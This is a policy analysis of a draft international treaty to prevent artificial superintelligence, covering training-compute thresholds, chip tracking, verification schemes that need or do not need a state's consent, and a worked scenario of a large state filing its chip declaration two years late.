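*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty that would stop progress towards AI much more capable than people, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and believe that such AI could cause human extinction.

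The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the level at which developers must notify the European Commission. The ban would cover runs like the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Negotiators could change the limits.

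The parties would have to locate their existing chips using compulsory reports, sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence, and then track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, as in the earlier examples, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore cross the lower threshold unnoticed, but it could hardly reach the higher one and break the ban.

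The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement because they lead in AI, and others could join later. If one of the two delayed its declaration while they were the only members, it would make up half of the council deciding how to respond. The draft partly allows for this by supporting each country's own efforts to check the other, so neither would depend entirely on a joint finding.

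Scher and colleagues hope that security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would persuade nearly every other state to join. States that stayed out would face sanctions, as well as export controls on AI chips and on what factories need to make them. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt dangerous AI projects. This plan assumes that the United States and China apply the pressure together, so it would be much weaker if either stayed out.

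A large state might do better to sign the agreement and delay its declaration than to stay out, because the export controls target states outside the agreement. Negotiators could prevent this by writing in a rule that treats a party as an outsider for chip imports until it files its declaration. The Montreal Protocol treats states that reject an amendment in much the same way.

Scher and colleagues intend the draft agreement as a goal to be reached in stages. They accept that the political will for it does not exist, and that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and would impose costs on industry.

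Other proposals set the ban much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. The choice largely determines how much a hidden data centre matters. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach each limit, again at 40 per cent of top speed:

| Hidden H100s | Would satellites find the site? | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
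| 100 | No | 293 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, if nobody hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days |

If the agreement banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a site that satellites would probably miss could break it in a month. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need about 100,000 chips to finish a run within a year, and other countries would have a good chance of seeing them. The lower limit gives more protection if small runs turn out to be dangerous, but it depends much more on honest declarations.

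### Which verification tools need consent?

Two groups of researchers published detailed verification schemes in 2025: Baker and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Harack and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the schemes have twelve kinds of tool in common. Baker's has three more and Harack's has five. They look less alike when sorted by whose cooperation each tool needs:

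| Whose cooperation it needs | In both schemes | Only in Baker's | Only in Harack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large state's | Inspectors, challenge inspections, cameras, instruments on or near the chips, proof of training, aircraft, legal protection for whistleblowers | Repeating declared training runs, reports of computing use | Approval before training, limits on the links between chips, electricity records |
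| The chip-making countries' | Tracking of production, a register of chip locations (at first) | None | Inspections of chip factories, licences built into chips |
| Nobody's | Satellites, human sources | Signals intelligence | None |

Most of the tools that could show what a chip is doing are in the first row. For example, to prove what it trained, a developer can save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. A verifier then reruns a few randomly chosen parts of the training and checks whether the results match. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but it cannot reveal a run on undeclared chips. It also requires the developer to supply the copies.

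The second row depends on where the chips come from. A chip with a built-in licence would stop working, or slow down, unless its owner periodically renewed the licence. A supplier could refuse renewal to a state that had not filed its declaration, which would extend the licensing gate past delivery. This approach would not work on existing chips that lack the feature, or on chips the state designs itself. Buyers would also dislike depending on a foreign government to keep their data centres running, and China already has other reasons to prefer its own chips.

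If the United States held back, the countries in that row would include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their companies have the production records and could in principle stop supplying American firms. Their governments would be very reluctant to do this, since the United States is their largest military partner and American companies are among their best customers.

Satellites, human sources and signals intelligence remain available against either country, but they can rarely show what the machines inside a building are computing.

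### A declaration that comes two years late

Suppose an agreement binds states as soon as they sign, bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and gives each party one month to declare its AI chips and data centres. A large state signs, then says it has no register of chips and needs two years to build one. Meanwhile, it keeps importing chips under licence and making its own.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
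|---|---|---|---|
| The state's reports | None | National totals at most | A declaration of 3 million chips |
| Export licences | 1.5 million imported chips, and who bought them | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Compliance panel | A finding that the declaration is missing | Answers or refusals to narrow questions | A comparison of the declaration with other records |
| Remote sensing | Most data centres above 10 megawatts | New buildings and extensions | Large sites missing from the declaration |

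In month 1, the delay is weak evidence of the state's intentions, as the late American chemical declarations showed. The other parties can still make a first estimate of how many chips the state has. They know of 1.5 million licensed chips, and they estimate that the state has made another 200,000 to 600,000 and that smugglers have brought in 100,000 to 300,000, for a total of 1.8 to 2.4 million.

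By month 12 the panel can test the state's excuse by asking a narrow question, such as whether a particular data centre in a satellite photograph contains AI chips and who runs it. A government building a register in good faith should be able to answer this about its largest sites long before it has counted every university's chips. If the state refuses to answer and can block the panel's decisions, the panel may not even be able to publish the refusal.

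The estimate also becomes less certain over time. Suppose licensed imports add 200,000 chips a year, which the exporters can count, and domestic factories add 300,000 to 500,000, which they can only estimate. By month 24 the total is between 2.8 and 3.8 million, assuming no more chips are smuggled in or scrapped, so the range has widened from 600,000 chips to 1 million.

When the declaration arrives, it lists 3 million chips, well within that range. These include 1.88 million licensed imports, 20,000 fewer than the exporters recorded. The gap is small, but 20,000 chips could complete a banned training run in about 15 days. The exporters have the serial numbers of the missing chips, so the panel can ask for proof that the owners scrapped them.

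The other 1.12 million chips on the list were made domestically or smuggled in. Outsiders estimate that this group contains 900,000 to 1.9 million chips, so the state could be hiding as many as 780,000 or none. Satellite images could help find any hidden chips if they were in a few large data centres, but not if the state had spread them among hundreds of small ones. Without inspections, nobody could show that the declaration was false.

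A late declaration can give an accurate count of chips, but it cannot show how the chips were used before it was made. In the 23 months after the missed deadline, 10,000 H100s could have completed more than twenty banned training runs. CFC-11 from an illegal factory stays in the air for decades, but a finished training run leaves nothing outside the data centre that instruments could measure later. Developers keep records of their runs, but they would have had nearly two years to lose or alter them.

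The parties could limit this damage by setting different deadlines for different duties. The state could have two years to count its small owners but be required to list its largest data centres at once and preserve all training records from the day it signed. Exporters could release chips in instalments as the lists arrived, like the payments to Russia's CFC producers. Monitors could also start tracking new domestic chips in month 1, which would keep the uncertainty at 600,000 instead of letting it grow, but the state would have to admit them to its factories.

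If the United States delayed in the same way, other countries would know more about its largest sites than about China's. American companies tell investors about their data centres, local governments publish building permits, and journalists and researchers can visit the area. Other countries would know less about military and intelligence sites, and they still could not check what any of the chips were computing.

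### Secrecy, sovereignty and falling compute needs

Governments would worry that inspectors might steal secrets. Someone with regular access to a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are or how an army uses the models. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information, and they expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

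Instruments could reduce this risk. A meter on a power or network cable can help distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model without reading the model, and some methods of proving a training run are designed to keep its contents private. But these tools are not finished, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether instruments outside the chips can cover every case. A state could reasonably refuse to rely on untested equipment, but it has much less reason to refuse to declare how many chips it has and where its largest data centres are, since its rivals probably already know about many of those centres.

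Concerns about sovereignty are harder to address by technical means, because a government may object to foreign officials in its companies' buildings even if they learn nothing secret. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze these objections, but warn that they may block an agreement before technical limits do. They also do not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

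The American and Chinese governments both expect AI to decide which of them is stronger. Trump said in November, in remarks that Frudd quotes, that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will see a limit on its own training as a much larger sacrifice than a visit to a chemical plant, and it will suspect that the other side is cheating. The usual reply is that inspections would be mutual and that states have accepted them before, as the United States eventually did for its private chemical plants, but chemical weapons were of little further use to the United States.

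The objection about falling compute needs would apply even if both governments cooperated. Suppose the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model halves every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips one month to train today would take 2,500 chips the same time after two years, and about 1,000 after a little more than three. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,000. In the delayed-declaration case, the two-year wait alone would make each hidden chip four times as useful to a violator.

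Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more sites. Scher and colleagues would instead slow the improvement by banning research that makes training more efficient. Monitors would have to verify the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, since researchers can develop an algorithm without a large data centre. That requires at least as much cooperation from the state as counting chips, and many scientists would find it more intrusive.

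Tracking new chips is more reliable. A chip that monitors have followed from the factory stays on their list no matter how little computing power a dangerous model needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to remain concentrated among a few producers for some years. This is a good argument for starting early, even with an incomplete agreement. Monitors may later have to find any chip sold before tracking begins, and a state that wants to hide chips gains more from delay than from a false declaration, because others could compare the declaration with their own records.
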